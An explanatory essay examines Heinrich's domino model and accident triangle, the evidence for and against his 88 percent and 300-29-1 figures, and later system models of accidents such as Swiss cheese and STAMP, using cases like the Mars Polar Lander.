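# Heinrich's domino model of accidents and its critique in AI safety engineering

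## What Heinrich claimed: the five dominoes and the accident triangle

Heinrich's domino model is a theory of how industrial accidents happen. It describes an injury as the last of five factors in a fixed order, each of which causes the next, like a row of falling dominoes. According to the model, removing one of the earlier factors prevents the injury. Herbert William Heinrich (1886–1962), an American insurance engineer, developed the model between the late 1920s and 1941. He also proposed the accident triangle, an estimate that for every serious injury there are hundreds of similar accidents that do little or no harm.

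Generations of safety managers learned both ideas, and both have drawn heavy criticism. Safety researchers have since proposed accident models that don't rely on a single chain of causes, and Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety argues against chain-of-events thinking for AI systems. People in this dispute often confuse the question of whether Heinrich's figures were sound with the question of whether accidents happen as a chain of events. The first depends on evidence about factories in the 1920s, and showing that the figures were wrong would not answer the second.

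### Heinrich and his book

Heinrich was the son of a working-class German immigrant and had no university education. According to OHS Professional (2021), he worked his way up to marine engineer before he became a safety manager in insurance. From 1925 to 1956 he was assistant superintendent of the engineering and inspection division at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut.

Heinrich was frank about his employer's interest in the subject. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper from about 1929, he told casualty actuaries, who calculate the price of accident insurance, that insurers profit when accidents fall and that their customers gain even more. He argued that for every dollar of compensation, an employer pays at least four, because an accident also stops work, breaks tools and delays orders.

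Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931 as part of a series of insurance books and revised it in 1941, 1950 and 1959. It contains much practical instruction on guards and lighting, but SAFTENG's *Book review* describes it as primarily a management book. The book's central chapters, which draw on articles Heinrich wrote between 1926 and 1929, address the people who run companies.

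Those chapters contain what safety researchers now call an accident model, a theory of how accidents happen that determines what investigators look for and fix. In his talk to the actuaries, Heinrich gave the example of an employee who, against instructions, takes the guard off the gears of a lathe and gets hurt. The insurers' statistical code of the time filed such an injury under metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears. Heinrich thought this nearly useless for prevention, since the lathe already had a guard. He argued that the recorded cause should be disregard of instruction, which would lead a foreman to talk to the worker rather than an engineer to inspect the gears.

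### The five dominoes

Heinrich's full sequence has five factors: ancestry and social environment, fault of the person, an unsafe act or a mechanical or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. He separates the accident, an unplanned event such as a fall or a collision, from the injury it causes.

Suppose that the worker at the lathe is an impatient young machinist. With some invented detail, the case runs through the whole row like this:

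| Factor | In the lathe accident | What removing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry and social environment | The machinist grew up among people who admired speed and laughed at caution | The firm screens applicants by background, or society changes how it raises children |
| Fault of the person | The machinist is impatient and thinks that rules are for beginners | A foreman trains the machinist, or moves them to less dangerous work |
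| Unsafe act or mechanical or physical hazard | The machinist takes the guard off to clean the gears faster and leaves it off | The foreman insists on the guard, or an engineer fits one that stops the lathe when it opens |
| Accident | A loose sleeve catches in the gears | A close-fitting sleeve leaves the gears nothing to catch |
| Injury | The gears crush two fingers | The cloth tears and the hand comes free, so that nobody is hurt |

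Heinrich focused prevention on the third domino, and the table suggests why. An employer can do little about anyone's childhood, and character changes slowly if at all. Once the sleeve is in the gears, the outcome depends mostly on luck. But the missing guard comes directly before the accident, and a foreman can see it and fix it the same afternoon. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) quotes his rule that the search for a remedy should stop at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause". He reserved psychology for cases where this simpler analysis brought no results.

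The first domino is the hardest to defend today. Heinrich meant it literally. TU Delft's *History of Safety Science* records that he believed people with a dubious hereditary or social background were more likely to have accidents. But the remedy he recommended, such as putting the guard back on a lathe, did not depend on that belief.

### When the dominoes appeared

Summaries of the model usually date it to 1931. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Theory of Accident Causes* (2011) does so, and *Linear and Latent Failure Models*, a chapter in the second edition of *Behind Human Error*, credits Heinrich with being the first, in 1931, to describe accidents as a linear series of events. That date is reasonable for the general idea but probably wrong for the image of falling dominoes.

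The idea is slightly older than the book. In the talk to the actuaries, Heinrich had already described three steps in order, a cause, an accident and an injury, though he did not yet present them as dominoes. For example, a worker knowingly does something unsafe, collides with a fixed object as a result, and breaks an arm.

The domino picture seems to have come after the first edition of 1931. TU Delft dates the metaphor to 1941, and Carsten Busch, a safety specialist who has written a book on Heinrich's life and work, reports in *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011) that he found it on page 13 of the 1941 edition. The biographical chapter of Busch's *Preventing Industrial Accidents* (2021) covers "Dominos and Cause Code" between the 1931 book and the war. *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a set of slides on Busch's research, dates versions of the Cause Code, Heinrich's scheme for classifying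 causes, to 1937 and 1941. Heinrich may therefore have used the dominoes in the later 1930s, but the 1941 edition is the earliest place where they can be located with confidence.

### The two ratios

Heinrich's third domino can be either a person's unsafe act or a workplace hazard. He attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents directly to unsafe acts and 10 percent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and he classed the other 2 percent as unpreventable. The Insurance Hall of Fame's *Herbert W. Heinrich* dates the release of this 88-10-2 ratio to 1928. Heinrich based it on 75,000 cases, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He assigned each accident either to a person or to a mechanical condition, never to both. By that rule, the lathe injury counts only as an unsafe act, even though the gears crushed the fingers.

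Heinrich was classifying only "direct" causes, meaning the third domino, the last thing to go wrong before the accident. The ratio doesn't explain why the worker acted unsafely. Later retellings have lost much of this distinction. The ILO Encyclopaedia even gives the 10 percent as "unsafe actions", which leaves out machines altogether.

The accident triangle is about severity. In a group of 330 accidents, Heinrich estimated, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Most people who meet these numbers picture a death at the top. Heinrich's definitions, which Manuele found nearly unchanged in all four editions, are much milder:

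- A major injury is any case that someone reports to an insurance carrier or to the state compensation commissioner.
- A minor injury is a scratch, bruise or cut of the kind that needs only first aid.
- A no-injury accident is an unplanned event, such as a slip or a flying object, that could have hurt someone or damaged property.

Heinrich added that the great majority of major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments, and that some involved no time off work. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries with days away from work in a year. The director took this as proof of the triangle, but by Heinrich's definitions all 31 were major injuries. To match Heinrich's ratio, the company would have needed 899 first-aid cases and 9,300 accidents without injury in the same year.

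The 300 at the bottom of the triangle are accidents, in which something has already slipped or flown, though they can be mistaken for unsafe acts. A machinist who runs a lathe without its guard all week but never touches the moving parts has committed many unsafe acts without having an accident. In the fourth edition, Heinrich guessed that 500 to 1,000 or more unsafe acts or exposures to hazards might precede each of the 300 accidents.

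Heinrich changed his description of which accidents belong in the group of 330. The chart in the 1931 edition included the statement that all 330 "have the same cause". In 1941 he removed that sentence and called the accidents "similar" and "of the same kind", and in 1950 he added that they involved the same person. He gave no reason for the changes. Under the narrower wording, the triangle describes one type of accident that keeps happening, such as a worker repeatedly slipping on the same oily floor, so it doesn't justify adding up all the injuries and deaths in a company. Heinrich also didn't treat the 300-29-1 ratio as fixed. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* notes that in the 1941 edition he gives a ratio of 1 to 82 to 2,553 at one point and concedes at another that nobody will probably ever know the exact number of no-injury accidents.

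### Three claims that come apart

Heinrich's account contains at least three claims: accidents form a sequence, most accidents result from unsafe acts, and minor and serious accidents have the same causes (the same-causes hypothesis). His followers and critics often treat these claims as one theory, to accept or reject as a whole.

The three claims tend to appear together because, in practice, each makes the others more useful. If accidents form a sequence, removing one factor is enough to prevent the injury. If that factor is usually an unsafe act, the foreman knows what to look for. And if minor accidents share their causes with serious ones, the foreman can learn which acts to stop before anyone is badly hurt. Heinrich drew this last conclusion himself, and held that minor injuries offered the most valuable clues to causes.

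None of the claims entails another, though, because each could be true of a factory where the other two are false.

In the first factory, every injury comes at the end of a neat row of events. The third domino is always a worn belt or a missing rail, and the defects that bruise people are not the defects that kill them. Accidents here form a sequence, yet unsafe acts cause none of them and the same-causes hypothesis is false. (Heinrich's second domino would still require some person's fault behind the missing rail, perhaps that of the fitter who left it off. That is not an unsafe act in his sense, which leads directly to the accident.)

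In the second factory, somebody breaks a rule before almost every accident. Breaking the rule causes harm only when it coincides with several other conditions, which can arise in any order and influence one another. Workers strain their backs by lifting boxes badly, while the deaths come from entering tanks without testing the air. So most accidents result from unsafe acts, but they follow no fixed sequence, and studying the back strains would not teach anyone about the tanks.

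In the third case, long shifts, inadequate maintenance and a worn hoist make one another worse. Together they cause one load to fall on an empty floor and another on a worker. The minor and serious accidents have the same causes, although no worker has done anything unsafe and no single sequence of events leads to the fall.

*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), a study of data from more than 25,000 workplaces, distinguishes two claims in the triangle, that less severe incidents outnumber severe ones in a triangular ratio and that similar causes underlie both. Counts alone can establish only the ratio. The second factory could easily record hundreds of strained backs for each death in a tank, and those counts would form a triangle even if the injuries and deaths had different causes.

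Most objections to Heinrich challenge only one of these claims. James Howe, a former safety official of the United Auto Workers, complains in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the pyramid has misled managers into thinking that major incidents will go away if they work on minor ones. If Howe is right, his objection weakens the same-causes hypothesis, at least as managers have applied it, but not the domino model. Showing that accidents have many interacting causes is an argument against the domino sequence, but it doesn't address whether near misses give useful warning.

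### Machines and employers

Heinrich has a reputation for blaming workers, and some of his writing justifies it. He wrote that "man failure is the heart of the problem" and that methods of control must be directed at it. In the 1941 edition, he also called for enforcing safety rules whatever a worker's reason for breaking them.

But Heinrich also wrote a good deal in the same book about making machinery safer. Its longest chapter, at nearly 100 pages, covers machine safeguards. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* lists several other passages, which show that he wanted both personal and mechanical causes eliminated as far as possible. He argued that measures applied to machines are more effective, even though machines make no mistakes of their own, and he expected the greatest gains at the design stage, before anyone works with the equipment.

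One of Heinrich's ten axioms of industrial safety was that management has the best opportunity and ability to prevent accidents and should therefore assume the responsibility. Elsewhere he placed "the initiative and the chief burden of activity in accident prevention" on the employer.

These passages do not contradict the 88 percent, because an accident can be caused by a worker's act and still be best prevented by changing the machine. If machinists keep taking guards off, Heinrich would record an unsafe act each time, but the best remedy may still be a guard that stops the lathe when it opens. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, the thesis behind the slides, found that recent critics often attribute views to Heinrich that his writings do not support. The books have been out of print for decades, and few of the people who argue about them have read them. Busch is sympathetic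 to Heinrich, but the text supports his reading on the machines and the employer's duty.

Heinrich knew that poor supervision and management could be underlying causes of unsafe acts, and he listed them as such in 1941. But he said little about them, played down their importance in the next chapter, and never redrew the dominoes to include them. When he wrote about using psychology to prevent accidents, he had employers apply it through supervisors to change employees. Manuele thinks this emphasis did the lasting damage, because managers who believed Heinrich's claim that unsafe acts caused 88 percent of accidents retrained workers instead of changing the work.

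## Do the numbers hold? Tests of the 88 percent figure and the triangle

### Charging each accident to one cause

Heinrich's 88 percent figure depends heavily on how he classified accidents. He attributed each of his 75,000 cases to either a person or a mechanical condition, so when an accident involved both, he had to leave one cause out.

Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, quotes the definition of a cause that Heinrich borrowed from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Under this definition, if changing any one of several conditions could have prevented an accident, the accident is attributed to the condition "most easily preventable". If Heinrich followed this definition for the 75,000 cases, the 88 percent is the share of accidents in which he thought a person's conduct was the easiest thing to change, which is different from the share that workers cause.

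Manuele describes a case that shows how much the rule can obscure. A plant produces a highly toxic, colourless, odourless gas in an enclosed area. Its two-level detection and alarm system is old and unreliable. An auditor recommends a three-level system, the accepted practice for that gas, and priority maintenance for the old one. Management decides against the new system and then cuts the maintenance staff by a third, so repairs fall behind. Employees are supposed to test for gas before they enter, but supervisors let them skip the test. One day the detectors and the alarm both fail, and an employee enters without testing and dies.

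Heinrich would probably have attributed this death to an unsafe act, entering without a test. His statistics would then have omitted the failed alarm, because he allowed only one cause per accident. Even if he had allowed two, they would have omitted the auditor's ignored advice, the staff cuts and the supervisors' tolerance, because he counted only direct causes. An analyst who attributed the death to the alarm would have omitted the skipped test instead.

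Pennsylvania's accident statistics give some idea of how often an injury involves both an unsafe act and a hazardous condition, because the state could record both for the same injury. Manuele takes the figures from a National Safety Council manual. Among 91,773 cases reported in 1953, hazardous mechanical or physical conditions contributed to 92 percent of the nonfatal injuries, and unsafe acts contributed to 93 percent. Since 8 percent had no hazardous condition and 7 percent had no unsafe act, at least 85 percent involved both. For deaths the shares were 94 and 97 percent, so at least 91 percent involved both.

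Now apply Heinrich's rule to the nonfatal injuries. An analyst who charged the person whenever possible would report 93 percent unsafe acts. One who charged the equipment whenever possible would report 8 percent at most. Heinrich's 88 percent fits comfortably in that range, so Pennsylvania doesn't contradict it as a count. It does suggest that the analyst's choice can matter more than what happened in the factory. (Shares this close to 100 percent also make one suspect that the state's form encouraged people to fill in one of each.)

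The underlying records were probably poor as well. Manuele found that insurance claims rarely had a place to record causes. Of the more than 1,700 later investigation reports he read, about 80 percent gave inadequate information about causes. Judith Erickson, a safety consultant, told Safety+Health that some of the people whose observations Heinrich relied on had a stake in blaming the employee.

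Manuele was a devoted follower of Heinrich into the 1960s. In *How to Improve Results* (2018), he recalls that companies used to respond to back injuries by training workers how to lift, which did not measurably reduce the injuries. When he visited the sites, he often found that the work itself required people to handle excessive loads.

### A triangle without records

Nobody can check the 300-29-1 ratio, because Heinrich's files are lost. Dan Petersen, who prepared the fifth edition of the book with Nestor Roos, told Manuele that they had only the earlier editions to work from.

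Heinrich's descriptions of his evidence raise further doubts. In the first three editions, he mentions "a most interesting and absorbing study" without giving its size. In the fourth, published 28 years after the first, he instead cites a study of over 5,000 cases. By his ratio, 300 of every 330 accidents injure nobody, so 5,000 cases would have to include about 4,500 records of such accidents. Firms seldom kept these records, and Heinrich himself complained that hardly any data existed.

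Heinrich made the problem worse by changing his description of the 330 accidents without reporting new data or analysis to justify the changes. The 1950 wording, in which all 330 involve the same person, would have required records of individual workers who had the same kind of accident hundreds of times. Manuele concludes that the database probably never existed. That is hard to prove, but the ratio is at best an estimate, as Heinrich called it.

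Frank Bird, who worked for the Insurance Company of North America, later produced a triangle from far more data. He analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and found a ratio of 1 serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Bird mixed industries and types of accident, while Heinrich had by then restricted his ratio to accidents of one kind. According to *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014), Bird's version became the most widely recognised.

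Rebbitt also collects ratios from other studies, including British figures for single industries:

| Source of the ratio | Serious or reportable injuries | Lesser injuries | Accidents without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | 1 | 29 | 300 |
| Bird | 1 | 10 | 630 |
| Fletcher, 50 plants of one multinational | 1 | 19 | 175 |
| British food manufacture | 1 | 5 | 48 |
| British oil production | 1 | 4 | 126 |
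| British hospital | 1 | 10 | 195 |
| British construction | 1 | 56 | 3,569 |

The definitions differ from row to row, so only large differences mean much. But construction had about 74 times as many accidents without injury per reportable injury as food manufacture, so no single ratio can describe both. The ratio also depends on the kind of work. Wright notes that railway maintenance workers tend to have either near misses or fatal accidents, with little in between.

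### Why a steady ratio says little about causes

Suppose a company has two hazards. Loose packaging on the floors causes 3,000 stumbles without injury and 290 bruises each year, but never anything worse. Faulty electrical cabinets cause 10 severe burns a year and no lesser accidents. Together, the totals are 3,000 to 290 to 10, which is Heinrich's 300-29-1 ratio.

The ratio will stay the same every year as long as neither hazard changes. If the company doubles its workforce and equipment, both hazards will do about twice as much harm, so the ratio will still hold. The packaging and the cabinets have nothing to do with each other, but the manager might reasonably mistake the constant ratio for a law.

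If the company clears its floors and halves the number of stumbles to 1,500, bruises will also halve, to 145, but there will still be 10 severe burns. A manager who trusted the ratio would have expected the burns to fall to 5.

Minor and serious accidents can also share causes without occurring in a stable ratio. Wright gives the example of a level crossing, where a driver who tries to beat the train may cause a collision. Its severity depends on the train's speed, weight and number of passengers, none of which caused the driver to take the risk. The same behaviour at two crossings could therefore produce very different proportions of deaths.

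### Small claims fell faster than large ones

American insurance data provide a test of what happens when accidents become less frequent. Manuele reports the change in the frequency of workers' compensation claims between 2005 and 2009, by size of claim and after adjusting for inflation:

| Size of claim | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| Less than $2,000 | −25% |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | −22% |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | −20% |
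| $50,000 to $250,000 | −14% |
| $250,000 and more | −9% |

The gap was even wider in an earlier comparison of 1999 and 2003. Claims above $50,000 declined about a fifth as much as claims under $2,000.

This is good evidence against the idea that reducing small accidents reduces serious ones by the same proportion. It is much weaker evidence against the same-causes hypothesis, because the data record costs, not causes. Claims fell in every group, and the small ones may have fallen faster partly because workers and employers found it easier not to report them.

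Petersen and Roos had drawn a similar conclusion from older figures in the fifth edition, published in 1980, long after Heinrich's death. Over 40 years, the frequency of injuries had fallen by 80 percent and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities by 67 percent. They considered this only a partial success. Wright interprets the same figures as showing that the two rates mostly fell together, which seems at least as fair.

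Rebbitt also cites a 2013 study of construction in American states that fits the triangle less well. Mendeloff and Burns found that states with low rates of nonfatal injury had high death rates, and vice versa. Other researchers blame poor injury reporting for this pattern. If they are right, a low count of minor injuries may sometimes be a bad sign.

### Comparing the causes themselves

A proper test of the same-causes hypothesis has to compare the causes of accidents across levels of severity, and Heinrich attempted one. Wright describes a chart in the 1931 edition, based on 50,000 accidents, in which causes such as faulty instruction and inattention account for similar shares of major, minor and no-injury accidents. But Heinrich gave each accident a single cause, apparently assigned all the causes himself, and said little about how he chose them. The chart is missing from every later edition,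 and he never explained why.

The fifth edition rejects the hypothesis outright. Petersen and Roos point out that electricity accounted for 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries, while handling materials accounted for 25 percent of temporary disabilities and only 6 percent of the most serious cases. Wright objects that these are types of accident and not causes, since the same bad training could lead to both a strained back and an electrocution. He is correct in Heinrich's terms, but the percentages should still worry a manager who hopes that counting back strains will give warning of electrocutions.

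Wright found similar confusion in most earlier tests, whichever side they supported. For example, researchers at a Shell site in Texas compared 408 major injuries with 6,435 minor ones and found that workers had been doing much the same things before both kinds. Workers had been assembling or disassembling equipment before 29 percent of the major injuries and 28 percent of the minor ones. The researchers took this as support for Heinrich, although what a worker was doing at the time of an accident is not the same as its cause.

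For a better test, Wright took 240 incidents from one British railway company. Of these, 17 killed or injured someone, 25 caused damage, and 198 were near misses. Wright coded them using a list of 21 causes, including fatigue, inattention and equipment design, and assigned 750 causes in all. Wright then compared each cause's share across the groups. Only training, procedures, and errors from a lack of knowledge differed significantly, and all three had a larger share in the incidents with deaths or injuries than in the near misses. Wright calls this qualified support for the hypothesis.

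"Qualified" is the right word because the 17 most serious incidents supplied only 78 causes, an average of fewer than four for each item on the list, so the test could easily have missed real differences. There is also a bias toward finding differences that aren't real. Formal inquiries investigated the worst accidents, while many near misses came from confidential staff reports that nobody could check with witnesses. A longer inquiry is more likely to uncover a problem with training or procedures, so the three differences may partly reflect how thoroughly people investigated.

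Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf published a British railway test in 2004, which later researchers cite as finding consistent causes across levels of severity. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (2007), Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf tested Dutch data on trains that passed a signal at danger and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.

Trains that pass red signals fit Heinrich's model almost ideally. A driver can miss two signals for the same reason, and whether a collision follows may depend on the track layout and on whether another train is in the way. Chemical plants are very different. Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whose work Wright discusses, found that almost all lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened away from the chemical process, for instance on stairs. Hale therefore proposed a separate pyramid for each type of accident,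 and expected near misses and serious accidents to share causes only where the near miss could have become serious.

In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) state the hypothesis this way: similar networks of influencing factors contribute to near misses and to harmful outcomes. This version does not require accidents to be chains.

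### What American mines show

In the largest study here, *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore tested whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a given year.

The unadjusted results support Heinrich. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death in the following year by 6.6, and each reportable event without injury multiplied them by 1.08. But bigger mines have more accidents of every kind. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of incident, the first figure dropped to 1.37 and the second to 1.02, though both were still statistically significant. Ordinary injuries, with or without lost workdays, no longer predicted deaths.

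Grouping mines by the total number of workdays lost or restricted through injury gave a clearer triangle. After the adjustment for hours, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year of mines with none. Mines with 1 to 16 days were no worse than those with none. So whether a triangle appears depends partly on how researchers sort the injuries.

When no one is injured, regulations require mines to report only certain dangerous events, and about three quarters of those in the data were unplanned falls of rock from a roof or a working face. Any of these falls might have killed someone. The predictive value of the reported events supports Hale's idea about potentially serious near misses, but it gives little reason to count every stumble.

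Yorio and Moore conclude that no fixed ratio exists, but that a mine with fewer lesser incidents should expect some reduction in deaths, of unknown size. The evidence supports the first conclusion well. The second goes a little beyond it, because they did not compare causes, and a badly run mine could have many incidents and many deaths with different causes. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of data from the same federal agency, again found, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths in the following year.

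### Which criticisms hit Heinrich

In *Discussing Heinrich, Part 3* (2011), a review of an earlier book by Manuele, Busch criticizes Manuele's focus on the numbers and asks why a safety professional should care so much about exact ratios. He thinks Heinrich's central idea is that serious and minor accidents share causes if the accidents are similar, and that Manuele leaves out the condition of similarity. He also thinks the 88 percent figure could well be right as a count of direct causes, depending on the definitions. In his view, the harm came from combining the figure with Heinrich's focus on direct causes, when prevention should concentrate on underlying causes.

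Heinrich's later wording answers some criticisms well. Manuele imagines a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor and, by Heinrich's ratio, would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt. The example refutes anyone who applies the ratio to every type of accident, as many later users did. Michael Taubitz, a former safety director at General Motors, told Safety+Health that the exposures that killed people there in the late 1980s had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Belief in the triangle made it hard to convince senior managers of this. They were relying on a pyramid for the whole company, which Heinrich's later wording does not support.

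Heinrich himself shares some of the blame. In a passage from the 1931 first edition, which Wright quotes, he claimed that the frequency of major injuries rises and falls with the frequency of no-injury accidents. This is very close to the claim of proportional reduction, so the compensation data count against the first edition as well as against his followers. He is also responsible for the single-cause rule and for not explaining his methods.

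Busch also complains that recent critics rarely ask why Heinrich's actions made sense at the time, though they urge investigators to ask this about workers. This is a fair criticism of how they treat Heinrich, but it doesn't make his numbers more reliable.

Later users of Heinrich's figure are responsible for turning a count of direct causes into a general explanation of accidents. Thomas Krause, a leading advocate of behaviour-based safety (observing and changing what workers do), repeated in his first book in 1990 that 80 to 90 percent of incidents have behavioural causes. But according to Manuele, Krause wrote in 2005 that dividing causes between behaviour and equipment isn't useful and can be harmful.

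## From a chain of events to a system of control: Swiss cheese and STAMP

Heinrich's figures, sound or not, leave open whether accidents have the form of a chain. A chain-of-events model explains an accident by a line of events, each causing the next, and Heinrich's dominoes are the simplest example. Such a model usually makes four assumptions:

- Something failed: a part broke, or a person did something wrong.
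- Causes run in one direction, from earlier events to later ones.
- There is a first or root cause, where the explanation can stop.
- Removing one link is enough to prevent the accident.

All of these suit the lathe accident, where putting the guard back would have been enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a leading critic of chain-of-events models, accepts that older methods worked for simpler machines, but argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that they do not work for systems that combine software, people and organisations.

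### Many causes instead of one: the Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a British psychologist, became interested in error through everyday slips. In the early 1970s, he was making tea while a noisy cat waited to be fed, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how he moved from studying such slips to studying disasters like Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Reports on the accidents of the 1980s showed that operator error alone explained little about why they happened.

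In 1987 Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched a new model on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes to represent a plant's defences, and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese. Reason published the familiar version in a medical journal in 2000.

Each slice of cheese is a defence, and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, which earlier decisions created and which can go unnoticed for years.

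In Manuele's gas plant case, the employee who entered without testing the air committed an active failure. The latent conditions included the unreliable alarm, the cut in maintenance staff and the supervisors' habit of letting people skip the test. An investigator using Reason's model would also ask why managers had rejected the auditor's advice.

The Swiss cheese model therefore drops the idea of a single root cause. It also drops the idea that each failure causes the next, since the broken alarm didn't make the employee skip the test. It allows for accidents without an active failure. But every hole is still a failure of some defence, and one sound slice is enough to stop the accident.

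### Is Swiss cheese still a chain?

Leveson thinks that Reason merely reinvented the domino model with slices of cheese. In a point-by-point reply, *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the Australian safety researcher Andrew Hopkins argues that she confuses two kinds of cause. A falling domino is a sufficient cause, because it knocks over the next one if nothing else changes. A failed barrier is only a necessary cause. If an employee dies in an accident that a working gas alarm would have prevented, the broken alarm was necessary for the death but could not have caused it alone.

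This difference is real but smaller than Hopkins suggests. Hopkins quotes Heinrich's admission that many things may break the chain, so that a person with faults may never act unsafely and an unsafe act may cause no accident. Heinrich's factors were therefore not strictly sufficient causes either. The remaining difference is that Heinrich thought each factor followed from the one before, while Reason's holes can appear separately.

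Leveson also objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. If the cut in maintenance staff caused both the gas plant's detectors and its alarm to fail, one decision opened holes in two slices, which is a common-cause failure. Hopkins grants that barriers are often not fully independent, but says the model is not at fault. This seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, because a picture of separate slices can encourage people to count defences without asking whether they could fail for the same reason.

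Reason's fuller diagrams provide a better answer. One from 1997 traces the holes back to the workplace and the organisation, so it can show how a single decision contributes to several failures. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the critics attack only the simplified version from 2000. They also describe a 1995 drawing that has two-way arrows for feedback and presents an accident as a loss of control over risks. This drawing comes close to the model Leveson later proposed, but Reason soon abandoned it.

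These drawings are a better defense of Reason's thinking than of the picture most people use. In a survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the Swiss cheese model, only half correctly read the arrow through the holes as a path toward an accident.

The objection about gradual change is harder to answer. According to Safeguard's *Pure reason*, the Swiss cheese model shows the result of weakened defences but not the process that weakens them. Reason once added a mouse nibbling at a slice, but the picture remained static. Latent conditions can build up over years, and the model doesn't explain why they tend to get worse.

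Larouzee and Le Coze would rather judge the Swiss cheese model by its usefulness than argue about whether it is linear. They consider it systemic because it includes senior decision-makers as well as frontline workers. They also suspect that some criticism has commercial motives, since consultants sell rival methods. But Reason and Wreathall also had a consulting firm, and neither side's motives show who is right.

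### The Mars Polar Lander

The Swiss cheese model keeps the assumption that something failed. Leveson's main evidence against it is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, reconstructed the probable sequence from the lander's design and from tests:

1. About 1,500 metres above the surface, while the lander was still on its parachute, its three legs unfolded. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground.
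2. The movement of the legs produced brief false signals. In tests these lasted on average between 5 and 33 thousandths of a second.
3. The software read each sensor every hundredth of a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It kept this record after the signal ended.
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software enabled the engine shutdown. It first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position, but the false signals had stopped, so every sensor passed.
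5. Because there was already a touchdown on record, the software shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 20 metres per second.

Nobody can confirm this sequence, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) calls premature shutdown the "probable cause". The review board had little doubt about it but could not rule out other causes. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) calls it the "most probable cause" but adds that nobody can know whether the lander reached powered descent. If it did, the engines almost certainly shut down too early.

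Leveson defines a failure as a part not meeting its specified requirements. By that definition, she argues, neither the legs nor the software failed. The sensors gave a false signal that engineers expected, and the software responded to it as specified. She calls this a component interaction accident, in which parts that meet their requirements together cause a loss. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the sensors and the software would have done the same thing.

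However, JPL's investigation found that the system requirements did forbid the use of sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. The software specification omitted this requirement, so the software met its own specification but violated the system requirements.

People also missed several chances to catch the problem. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the software reviews. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing kept the sensors from registering anything. The team corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but never repeated the unfolding.

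So the lander is good evidence that an accident can happen without a part breaking, but not that one can happen without anyone making a mistake. The loss can still be described as a chain of events, from the missing sentence to the crash.

The crash also shows why removing one link may not be enough. Engineers corrected the software for the next lander with one line of code, and the same fix would have prevented this crash. But JPL found several other design weaknesses, any of which could have ended the mission. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas depended on one person. NASA had developed the lander and an orbiter together for about the cost of its previous Mars lander alone. It had already lost the orbiter ten weeks earlier because the contractor supplied navigation data in English instead of metric units. Fixing either mistake would not have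 changed the overwork and weak testing that made both more likely.

### Interaction and drift

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and are so tightly coupled that failures spread before operators can understand them. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Adding a safety device may not help, since it also adds new interactions.

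Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves everyday work toward the limits of safety. Leveson discusses his analysis of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. To stay on schedule, the first officer had left the deck without waiting to see the doors closed, which was common practice. The crew had also filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow, because the loading ramp did not suit this type of ship. Together, these practices left very little safety margin.

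### STAMP: safety as control

Leveson drew on Rasmussen's work to develop STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Even when something has broken, investigators mainly ask why the controls did not keep the system within safe limits.

These limits are called safety constraints. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. These constraints conflict if there is a fire in a tunnel, so the designers have to decide in advance how to handle that case.

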